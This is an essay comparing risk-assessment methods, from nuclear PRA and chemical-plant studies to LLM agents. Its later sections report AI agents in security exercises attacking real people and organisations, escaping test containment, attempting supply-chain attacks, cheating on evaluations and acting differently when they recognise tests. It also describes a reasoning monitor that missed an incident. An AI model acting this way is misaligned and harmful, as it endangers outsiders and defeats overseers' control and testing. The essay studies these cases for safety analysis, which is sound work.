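The Reactor Safety Study estimated in 1975 that an American reactor would have a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2014, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This was one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right for all of these reactors, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been 4%.

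Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to missing scenarios. The study had not considered the poor control-room instruments that misled operators at Three Mile Island, and the operators' actions at Chernobyl were outside the scope of any risk analysis at the time. Only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, and counting it alone gives a rate of one in 15,000, close to the prediction. A single accident is weak evidence that the predicted rate was right, but the other two are good evidence that the study's list of scenarios was incomplete.

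The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejects the worldwide count as a test. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) point out that using it means treating all reactors as interchangeable, though their designs differ and operators have made them safer over time. This is a fair objection to using the world average for one plant, but it also means that accident counts can't confirm a low figure for that plant. Siu and colleagues accept that the accidents in a probabilistic risk assessment are usually too rare to check the estimates this way. They base their confidence on component data, reviews of the models and continuing inspections.

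A better argument for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is that it identified risks that had received too little attention. Designers of nuclear plants had concentrated on the break of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study showed that a small break could contribute more to the risk, and that human error and the failure of several backups from one cause deserved far more attention. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined a small loss of coolant with operators' mistakes. Later PRAs drew attention to fires, floods and the loss of all electrical power at a plant, and showed that the dominant danger varied from plant to plant. Operators and regulators acted on many of these findings before any accident forced them to.

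The analysts had to trace how failures combine and get their relative sizes roughly right, but none of this required an accurate total. According to Hamlin, Canga and colleagues in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, the shuttle's PRA had the same purpose of identifying what contributed to the risk, and how much, so that managers could decide what to fix.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

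A European project called ASSURANCE tested how much risk estimates depend on who makes them, which accident records can't show. Between 1998 and 2001, it gave seven experienced teams the same ammonia storage plant to analyse. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams shared the plant's documents, a site visit and a set of assumptions. Six estimated yearly frequencies for the same list of accidents.

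| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break of a 4-inch pipe | 0.000059 | 0.00073 | 12 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 0.0000005 | 0.000013 | 26 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 0.0000041 | 0.0058 | 1,400 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 0.00000002 | 0.0004 | 20,000 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 0.00000015 | 0.0037 | 25,000 |

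Much of the spread came from what the teams counted rather than from how often they thought steel breaks. For the 10-inch pipe, they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres. Some assumed the pipe was in use all year and another assumed 20 hours a year, which alone changes the answer more than 400-fold. A reviewer could find and correct such differences by asking each team what it had counted, but a company that sees only the final number can't detect them. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams.

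The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. Four of the six thought the ship unloading arm was the most likely to fail, and all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last or near last. But one team ranked failure of the 10-inch pipe as the most likely accident, while another ranked it among the least likely.

The teams' total accident frequencies differ less than their most divergent individual estimates, because the few largest entries dominate each sum and a huge disagreement over a tiny frequency barely affects it. The totals still range from one accident about every 90 years to one about every 4,000 years, a 45-fold difference that is far too wide for an insurer to set a price.

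### Forecasts about AI

Forecasts of AI capability have had a clearer test than forecasts of harm. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how well AI systems would do on several tests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their answers with what happened. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

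Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The four questions are closely related, so this is closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. It still shows that averaging many forecasts doesn't remove an error most of the forecasters share.

A correct forecast of capability would leave much of the risk unknown. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model, what they attack and what obstacles they face. In the same tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. The institute found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term danger, so the results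 do not show which group to believe.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider much the same three sources of probability as Knight did. There are no past cases similar enough to extinction by AI to count, and nobody can calculate its probability from a model, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

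A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.01%. Probably none of them will happen, but that would also be unsurprising if 1% were correct, so the forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 100 and still have an excellent score. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

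One reply is that people make such judgements even when they don't state them. A government that spends nothing on a danger, for example, is acting as if the danger were unlikely. The writer Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), defends percentages as statements of confidence, much as Kaplan and Garrick did. The reply is a good reason to state estimates openly, but it doesn't make them accurate.

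Touzet and colleagues offer a more practical reply, which is to break the path to a harm into steps, have trained experts estimate each one by a structured procedure, report the uncertainty, and revise the model as tests and incidents add evidence. This helps with a harm like fraud, where investigators can check several of the steps, but nobody could check the last steps to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against policies that depend on a single estimate of the probability of extinction, but much weaker against estimates of harms that happen often enough to count.

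### Risk matrices and hazard lists

Organisations that distrust exact probabilities often use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such a grid can rank risks less accurately than random guessing. The problem is worst when the more severe events are also the rarer ones, which is common. In the following invented example, "high" means a probability above 50% or a cost above $50,000. An event with one high rating counts as a medium risk, and an event with none counts as a low risk.

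| Event | Probability | Cost | Rating | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 70% | $5,000 | Medium | $3,500 |
| Leaked order histories | 37.5% | $37,500 | Low | $14,063 |
| Leaked payment details | 5% | $70,000 | Medium | $3,500 |

The matrix puts the largest risk last. A company could move the boundaries to fix this case, but other events would then fall in the wrong bands. The bands also rely on words that people understand differently. In ASSURANCE, Lauridsen and colleagues found that the teams meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event".

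The seventh ASSURANCE team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, instead of estimating frequencies. By that measure, the rupture of a truck's tank was among the most likely accidents, although the six other teams had ranked it at or near the bottom. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the number of barriers against an accident means little without a judgement of how good each one is.

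Hazard analyses have rarely been tested against later accidents. Neither the comparison of FMEA with STPA nor Google's STPA pilot was such a test. In one case where the analysis came first, the space shuttle Challenger was lost when a seal failed in a booster rocket joint. The investigating commission found that NASA's list of critical items, which was based on its failure modes analysis, had included that joint since 1982 as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Managers waived the requirement for a reliable backup and continued to fly.

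The analysts had found the hazard, but they ranked hazards by severity, which put the joint level with hundreds of other parts that could destroy the shuttle. A rough estimate of how likely each part was to fail might have singled out the joint, which had already shown damage on several flights. But that estimate might also have been too optimistic, like the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Neither method covers scenarios that nobody has thought of.

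### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which suggests multiplying the two. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show that each part of the definition can be read in several ways and that the European Commission has not provided a method for calculating risk.

The probability of harm depends on how the event is defined. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in a single conversation, the chance of at least one such harm in a year with a million conversations is 63%. Companies that assess their own systems can choose the interpretation that makes the risk look smaller. They could also collect very little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such tactics "risk hacking" and suggest requiring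 estimates under several interpretations.

Severity is hard to estimate because the Act protects fundamental rights, and money is a poor measure of the loss of free expression or a fair trial. Courts sometimes value an injury in money, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. More often, they decide which of two rights weighs more in a given case. Gasiola and colleagues think these rankings, combined with a coarse scale, are enough to compare severities.

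The third difficulty is how to combine severity and probability. Multiplying them gives a low score to an extremely severe harm with a tiny probability. A regulator who instead assesses severity first will keep that harm under consideration and estimate probabilities only for the severe cases. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies the second approach. It bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how often harm results. Providers of systems on its high-risk list can avoid that classification if they show that their use poses no significant risk.

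Severity-first assessment saves effort and avoids the least reliable numbers, but it can miss small harms that accumulate. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly. An assessor would have to judge the severity of the whole stream of posts to notice the cumulative harm.

Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models commit to modelling systemic risks and estimating their probability and severity. The estimates can be quantitative or qualitative, and can be presented in a risk matrix, so a company can meet this part of the code with a method that has the faults Cox described.

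Developers of the most capable models also set capability thresholds. For example, a developer might have to add certain safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Measuring what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people will try to misuse it. But the threshold still relies on an unstated judgement of probability, because whoever set it decided that models below it were safe enough without those safeguards.

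An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that this "if-then" approach assumes a less hazardous model leads to less harm. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, though weak public services and decaying infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. It also cites reports of chatbot users whose long conversations made the model's safety training less effective. The essay recommends that policymakers start with a harm and trace how people, institutions and software produce it.

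Some developers and government institutes favour safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can use a probability where one is available and a physical limit where none is. Touzet and colleagues warn that it is no substitute for a risk model, since it isn't meant to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely each one is.

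A safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that it no longer does when companies are in a hurry and AI tools write convincing documents. They propose that the decision-maker should have to explain the safety case's argument, predict how the system will behave and say what they do not understand. They applied this to an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also designed tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken them yet.

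They also ask whether each simplification in the argument is "true enough" for the decision. This standard is useful for probabilities too, because a badly wrong estimate can still lead to the right choice.

### Rankings, thresholds and totals

A company deciding which danger to tackle first needs only a ranking, and an error that inflates every frequency equally doesn't change the ranking. PRA has a fairly good record of ranking dangers, as shown by the nuclear industry's early discoveries and the ASSURANCE teams' broad agreement about the ship unloading arm.

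Other decisions depend on whether a probability is above or below some value. An estimate is good enough for these if its likely error is smaller than its distance from that value. All six estimates for the ship unloading arm would satisfy a regulator who accepted one failure in 100 years. If the limit were one in 10,000 years, the plant would fail on four teams' estimates and pass on two. For the support agent, past errors in estimates for new systems suggest allowing for a true risk up to ten times the estimate. The company could then justify full autonomy only if it estimated the chance of an attack to be below about 0.6%.

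The most demanding decisions require an estimate of total risk. An insurer needs one to set a premium, and a government may want one to judge whether a technology is more dangerous than the one it replaces. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with fixed limits on tolerable risk. They note that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine sectors all combine probabilities with firm requirements that apply whatever the estimate. AI regulation would have to rely mainly on such requirements at first. If it relied on a limit on total risk instead, each developer would have a reason to choose assumptions that kept its estimate within the limit. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates differed 45-fold even without that incentive.

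### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to repeat ASSURANCE with an AI product. Several teams would estimate the same harms before release, and the organisers would publish the estimates, the assumptions behind them and the decision each team would have made. If the teams reached the same decision despite different estimates, the differences would matter much less. Teams using hazard analysis or a risk matrix should take part on the same terms, and their lists should stay sealed until incidents occur.

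Someone would then have to count the incidents. Suppose similar companies each face either a 2% or a 10% chance of an attack each year. Fifty companies would average one attack a year at the lower rate and five at the higher. Treating three or more attacks as a sign of the higher rate would give the wrong answer about 8% of the time if the true rate was 2%, and about 11% of the time if it was 10%. One year of honest reporting by 50 companies could therefore usually distinguish the two rates, provided that the companies were alike and no attacker struck many of them at once.

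Distinguishing one harm in 10,000 company-years from one in 2,000 with similar confidence would take about 10,000 company-years of records. No such record can exist for a catastrophe that would happen only once. Forecasters can still score predictions about earlier steps, such as attempted attacks or failures of a particular safeguard, and use those scores to judge which parts of a larger estimate deserve any trust.

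## Which methods hold for LLM-based systems?

A record of past failures helps a forecaster only if the next system resembles the ones in the record. LLM-based systems often don't resemble earlier ones, for five reasons. People can type anything into them, suppliers keep replacing the models, opponents adapt to the safeguards, a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and thousands of copies of one model can fail together. Each of these properties breaks an assumption behind some methods but leaves others usable.

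### Unrestricted inputs

Engineers assess a power grid by diagramming its generators, transformers and breakers, finding out how often each one fails, and combining the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defends PRA for advanced AI but accepts that this calculation does not carry over, because a neural network does not break down easily into parts with known failure rates. An analyst has to treat the model as a single part and estimate how it will respond to each kind of message, using a list of kinds that is never complete. Methods that use ranges of probability, maximin or minimax regret also depend on this incomplete list.

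Statistical limits work better with free text. A random sample of 999 conversations contains odd messages about as often as future conversations will, so nobody has to list them in advance. But a message that appears once in 100,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so the company would probably learn nothing about its effect.

The $50 limit on refunds works whatever the customer types, but it does not prevent false answers. A designer can extend this kind of protection by replacing free text with a list of choices. For example, the support agent could select from the logged-in customer's own orders instead of typing an order number.

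### Models and prompts that change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

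According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards, the network had no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to real break-ins. The contrast between the models is more useful because it shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

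A probability estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been useless for its successors, and a range wide enough to cover all three models would have run from almost 0% to almost 100%. The guarantee from a calibration set also stops holding when the supplier replaces the model. Even a table of payoffs can go out of date, since a more capable agent may do more damage with the same permissions.

The company can keep the old version running until the new one passes the same tests. If the supplier updates the model every month and the company labels 999 cases each time, its staff must label about 12,000 cases a year. Changing the agent's instructions can alter its behaviour as much as changing the model, so the company would have to retest after that too. Outside testers may not be able to repeat their tests on each new version. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*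 reports that Anthropic did not give AISI early access to a new version of Claude.

Limits enforced by software outside the model still apply after the model is updated. An STPA control diagram also stays valid as long as the tools, permissions and staff duties don't change, but the analyst should reread the loss scenarios with the new model's abilities in mind.

### Opponents who adapt

Game theory deals with an adaptive adversary by listing the adversary's options instead of estimating how likely each one is. Gutfraind and Bier recommend minimax and randomisation, which they say can guarantee security even against adversaries with large resources.

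Suppose the company's staff have time each day to review either large refunds or address changes, but not both. An attack costs the company nothing if they review it. The table shows the company's loss from one attack.

| | Staff review refunds | Staff review address changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through refunds | 0 | 100 |
| Attack through address changes | 300 | 0 |

If staff always review address changes, an attacker who notices will use refunds, and the company will lose 100. Let p be the chance that staff review refunds instead of address changes on a given day. The average loss is 100(1 − p) from an attack through refunds and 300p from an attack through address changes. Both equal 75 when p is 1/4. The company can therefore hold its average loss to 75 per attack, whichever route the attacker takes, by reviewing refunds on a randomly chosen quarter of days and address changes on the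 rest.

This works even if the attacker doesn't want to harm the company, since the average is the same for both routes. But the company must know the payoffs, keep each day's choice secret and list every route. If a third route costs 200 and nobody reviews it, the attacker can use it. The calculation also doesn't give the number of attacks in a year, which the company needs to know to decide how many reviewers to employ.

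Another fix is to measure how much work an attack takes. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation, an improvement of about 40-fold. They could still bypass every system they tested in some way. A failure rate would not show this improvement if persistent attackers always succeeded eventually.

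The work of finding an attack deters thieves only when it costs more than they can steal. If an attack takes $500 of work to find and each use yields $50, the thief breaks even on the tenth use and profits after that. The company therefore needs to limit total payouts as well as each payout. It should also expect the cost of an attack to fall. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated network cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

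### Behaviour in tests and in use

Capability tests measure what a model can do. AISI says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem. One reason is evaluation awareness, where a model picks up signs that it is being tested and may act differently as a result.

Evaluation awareness breaks exchangeability between tests and real use when a model behaves differently in the tests it recognises, and running more tests does not fix this. Suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and fails 0.1% of the time when it does, but 2% of the time when it does not recognise a test. As the number of tests grows, the measured failure rate approaches 0.86%. In real use there are no tests to recognise, so the failure rate is 2%. A PRA that took its frequencies from those tests would have the same error.

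In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four advanced models they tested. This is reassuring about the scenarios they ran, but it would support a numerical upper bound on sabotage in real use only if the models behaved the same way there.

Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic then simulated one of the incidents. Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were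 simulated, so they might have held back in a real setting.

A model's statements about its situation are weak evidence, though. During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was on the real internet. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with added evidence that the setting was real, the model stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous. In a separate incident, AISI edited the record of the model's progress to state that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the edit did not reduce the rate of attacks.

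A company can reduce the gap by treating early use as part of the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review. It recommends releasing systems in stages, monitoring them live and requiring permission to be renewed. This approach suits harms that a company can absorb or reverse. For other harms, the company needs limits that work whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

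### One model in many places

Suppose 1,000 shops use the same support agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs 10 units. The average total loss is 100 units a year. If the failures are independent, about ten shops have one each year, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in a million. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 shops have one, for a total loss of 10,000 units.

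The single risk figure is 100 in both cases, but Kaplan and Garrick's curve shows the difference. Analysts have used PRA for such common-cause failures in nuclear plants for decades, and it is probably the best method for them once they have identified the cause. A statistical limit on the average error rate still allows all the errors to happen on one day. Maximin accounts for shared failures only if the worst payoff in the table includes the failure of all the copies.

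Anthropic's incidents included four runs of one model that all attacked the same company, whose name matched the fictional target's. One partner had built the exercises in all four incidents. An analyst who counted every run as separate evidence would be too confident in the resulting rate.

Copies can also influence each other. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in July 2026 in which one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts the first agent had left behind. Multiplying the agents' individual chances of failure as if they were independent would underestimate how often such agents fail together.

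Layers of defence have the same weakness. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught its three main incidents. Its cyber misuse classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in a coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that examined the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the setting was simulated.

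Because layers can share a weakness, designers use layers that work in different ways. A payment limit, for example, does not depend on the model's reasoning, so a mistake in that reasoning cannot change the limit. Designers also have to test the layers together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a US government team first judged two weaknesses in an agent to be useless to attackers, but later found a combined attack that worked about half the time. An FMEA that examined each weakness separately could have led to the same misjudgment.

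### How the methods compare

The following table gives the main difficulty for each method, or the reason it still works.

| Method | Unrestricted inputs | Model or prompt changes | Adaptive adversary | Test differs from use | Copies fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities | Scenarios are missing | Estimates go out of date | Attack rate depends on the safeguards | Test frequencies mislead | Works if analysts know the shared cause |
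| Ranges of probability | Scenarios are missing | Range must cover the next version | Upper limit is hard to justify | Range must cover the gap | Needs a range for joint failure |
| Rules without probabilities | Worst case may be missing | Payoffs may change | Works if routes and payoffs are known | Works if payoffs do not come from tests | Worst case must include every copy |
| Statistical limits | Works for the same mix of inputs | Needs new calibration | Guarantee fails | Guarantee fails | Limits the average, not the cluster |
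| Hazard analysis and protective design | Limits on actions work; false answers remain | External limits work; scenarios need review | External limits work; filters may not | External limits work | Similar layers fail together |

The last row looks strongest partly because a fixed limit is meant to do less than the other methods. It prevents one kind of action and gives no information about the harms that remain.

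### Ten runs out of 122

AISI ran its July 2026 exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI says agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

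Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs. AISI used it in 43 runs in total, so its rate was 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one run out of 35, and the other five models for none out of 44. If the runs were independent, the 95% range for Mythos 5 would be roughly 10% to 36%, but some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, so the true uncertainty is greater.

AISI could calculate a frequency soon after it knew what to count, but it had not designed the exercise to measure this behaviour. General network monitoring alerted staff, who then searched the records. AISI writes that it did not anticipate agents using internet access to act against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

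The frequency also depends on which runs an analyst counts. These figures combine counts from AISI and Anthropic, which define harmful behaviour somewhat differently.

| Runs counted | Harmful runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation of one incident | About 80% |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise | 9 of 43, or 21% |
| Claude in security exercises with possible internet access | 6 of about 141,000, or 1 in 23,500 |
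| All the Claude records that Anthropic searched later | 7 of about 481 million, or 1 in 69 million |

The 141,000 records came from a hurried search that missed a fourth incident. Most of the 481 million offered no comparable opportunity for harm, so the lowest rate mainly reflects how rarely the opportunity arose. An analyst could use all these figures in a PRA, with one probability for the opportunity arising and another for what the model does when it arises. A company that took the wrong row as its overall risk could misjudge that risk by a factor of millions.

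### Two successive models

AISI later used a fully simulated test to measure how often models would attack targets outside the scope of their task through software those targets rely on (a supply-chain attack). GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the filters against cyber misuse, and it said the main limitation of the results was that models may have recognized the simulation.

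An estimate based on GPT-5.6 Sol would have been too low for its successor by a factor of 4.6, and a clean test of GPT-5.5 would not have predicted either model's figure. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on systems outside that scope.

In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked the other way round. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings.

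Both sets of results may be right for their own conditions. The office tests are closer to the work of a support agent, so the company should give them more weight, but it should also test the model with its own tools and instructions. The company can't conclude from either result alone that the newer model is safer.

Where a test starts also matters. Anthropic replayed the attempt on the public software project from one point in the record, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so an analyst doing a PRA would multiply it by the chance of getting there.

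### Whether anyone had listed the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from one of the company's internal security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, Help Net Security reports. Such escapes were a known hazard, and in March 2026 AISI had published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of the closed environments where testers run them.

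Before the incidents, Anthropic had also published a list of six risk pathways, including a model copying itself out of the company's control and a lasting unauthorised deployment inside the company. None of the six headings mentions an attack on an outside organisation during a test, though the list also has an entry for "other pathways". The same document discusses closed test environments as a safeguard, so Anthropic had considered containment.

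In the AISI exercise, the warning came even closer to the event, four days before the unsanctioned actions against real people began. On 21 July, AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its security evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

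The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", since the agents had internet access and no filters against cyber misuse. Hindsight may have made the outcome seem more predictable, but he relied only on facts that AISI had beforehand. An analyst using STPA would have drawn an arrow from the agent to the internet and asked which commands along it could cause harm. OpenAI says that the instructions named the networks in scope but did not tell the agents how they could use the open internet. STPA is designed to reveal missing constraints like this.

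People had already listed escape and out-of-scope action as broad hazards, so the incidents don't show that the harm was unimaginable. But people had not worked out what these hazards could mean for real people outside the test. By September, OpenAI listed unauthorised action by the model as one of two pathways to severe cyber harm, alongside malicious users. Listing this pathway should help with repetitions of these events. But according to Help Net Security, AISI says that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

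### The reply from probabilistic risk assessment

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment reply that analysts can model change and adversaries. Wisakanto and colleagues propose replacing a component's fixed failure rate with a "time-varying failure surface" to account for systems that find new ways to fail. They ask assessors to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

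Modelling how an adversary responds to the company's choice can change the decision. If the support agent faces a 5% chance of attack whatever the company does, full autonomy is worth 54.8 on average and human approval 50.7, as calculated earlier. But suppose approval makes theft less profitable, so the probability of attack is 5% under approval and 30% under full autonomy. Full autonomy is then worth −91.2, while approval is still worth 50.7. Approval is better whenever full autonomy attracts attacks in more than about 5.7% of years, so the company doesn't need to know the 30% exactly.

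This is a good answer to the claim that PRA cannot deal with adversaries at all, but it is less convincing when models change. If the bands are 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, the rates of 6.3% and 29.2% fall into different bands, so even a coarse estimate would have been wrong after one change of model. To draw next year's failure surface, analysts need a forecast of models that don't yet exist, and AISI's prediction about its simulated network shows how badly such a forecast can fail.

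The recorded assumptions may be more useful than the estimates. If AISI had written in its file "we accept live internet access because current models do not use it against outsiders", a more capable model would have been an obvious reason to check whether that was still true. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, and they expect the most dependable numerical assurances to come from proofs. Hazard analysts and designers would agree with much of this.

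### A narrow system and a broad one

A chatbot that answers employees' questions from a fixed set of documents, like the one at Amazon, has few of the difficult properties. Employees can still type anything, but the chatbot can only reply. The company can keep the same model and documents for a year and collect a sample of real questions.

Suppose staff find 12 false answers in a random sample of 600, or 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.5%. If employees ask 50,000 questions a year and each false answer costs $20 to correct, the yearly cost is about $20,000 and probably between $10,000 and $35,000. The company can then compare this with the cost of checking answers. PRA and a conformal limit that makes the chatbot refuse doubtful questions both suit such a system. Gutfraind and Bier expect risk management to move towards probabilities as data accumulate, which is most plausible here because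 the data stay relevant for long enough to accumulate.

The sample is still a poor guide to rare but very harmful answers, such as wrong advice about a dangerous chemical. On dangerous topics like this, the company could have the chatbot show the relevant page instead of writing an answer. The company should also control who can edit the documents, since an outsider who can change them could be an adversary.

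An agent with internet access and permission to run programs has all five difficult properties. It can receive input from any web page, and its designer cannot easily list what it might do. Records from one version may be of little use for predicting how the next will behave. For such an agent, hazard analysis and external limits should come first, starting with whether the task needs live internet access. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as it intended.

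AISI made similar changes after its own incident. It now requires staff to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default, and it is adding finer controls on network access and live monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions. AISI's main work is measuring what models do, but it says in its report that containment should not depend on a model complying with the boundaries.

Measurement is still useful for a broad agent. A company can run repeated tests to compare two versions under the same conditions, or to find out how many known attacks a monitor catches. It can also check whether its decision changes across the range of plausible attack rates. When the possible loss has no credible upper limit and nobody can isolate the agent, the case for following maximin and not deploying it becomes much stronger.

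The support agent lies between these two systems, and different methods suit different parts of it. The company can sample answers about delivery times to estimate their error rate. It can set fixed limits on refunds and review some refund requests at random, and it can use the one-day hold for address changes. If the company later lets the agent browse the web, it will have to reassess every part, because any page the agent reads could then influence a refund.
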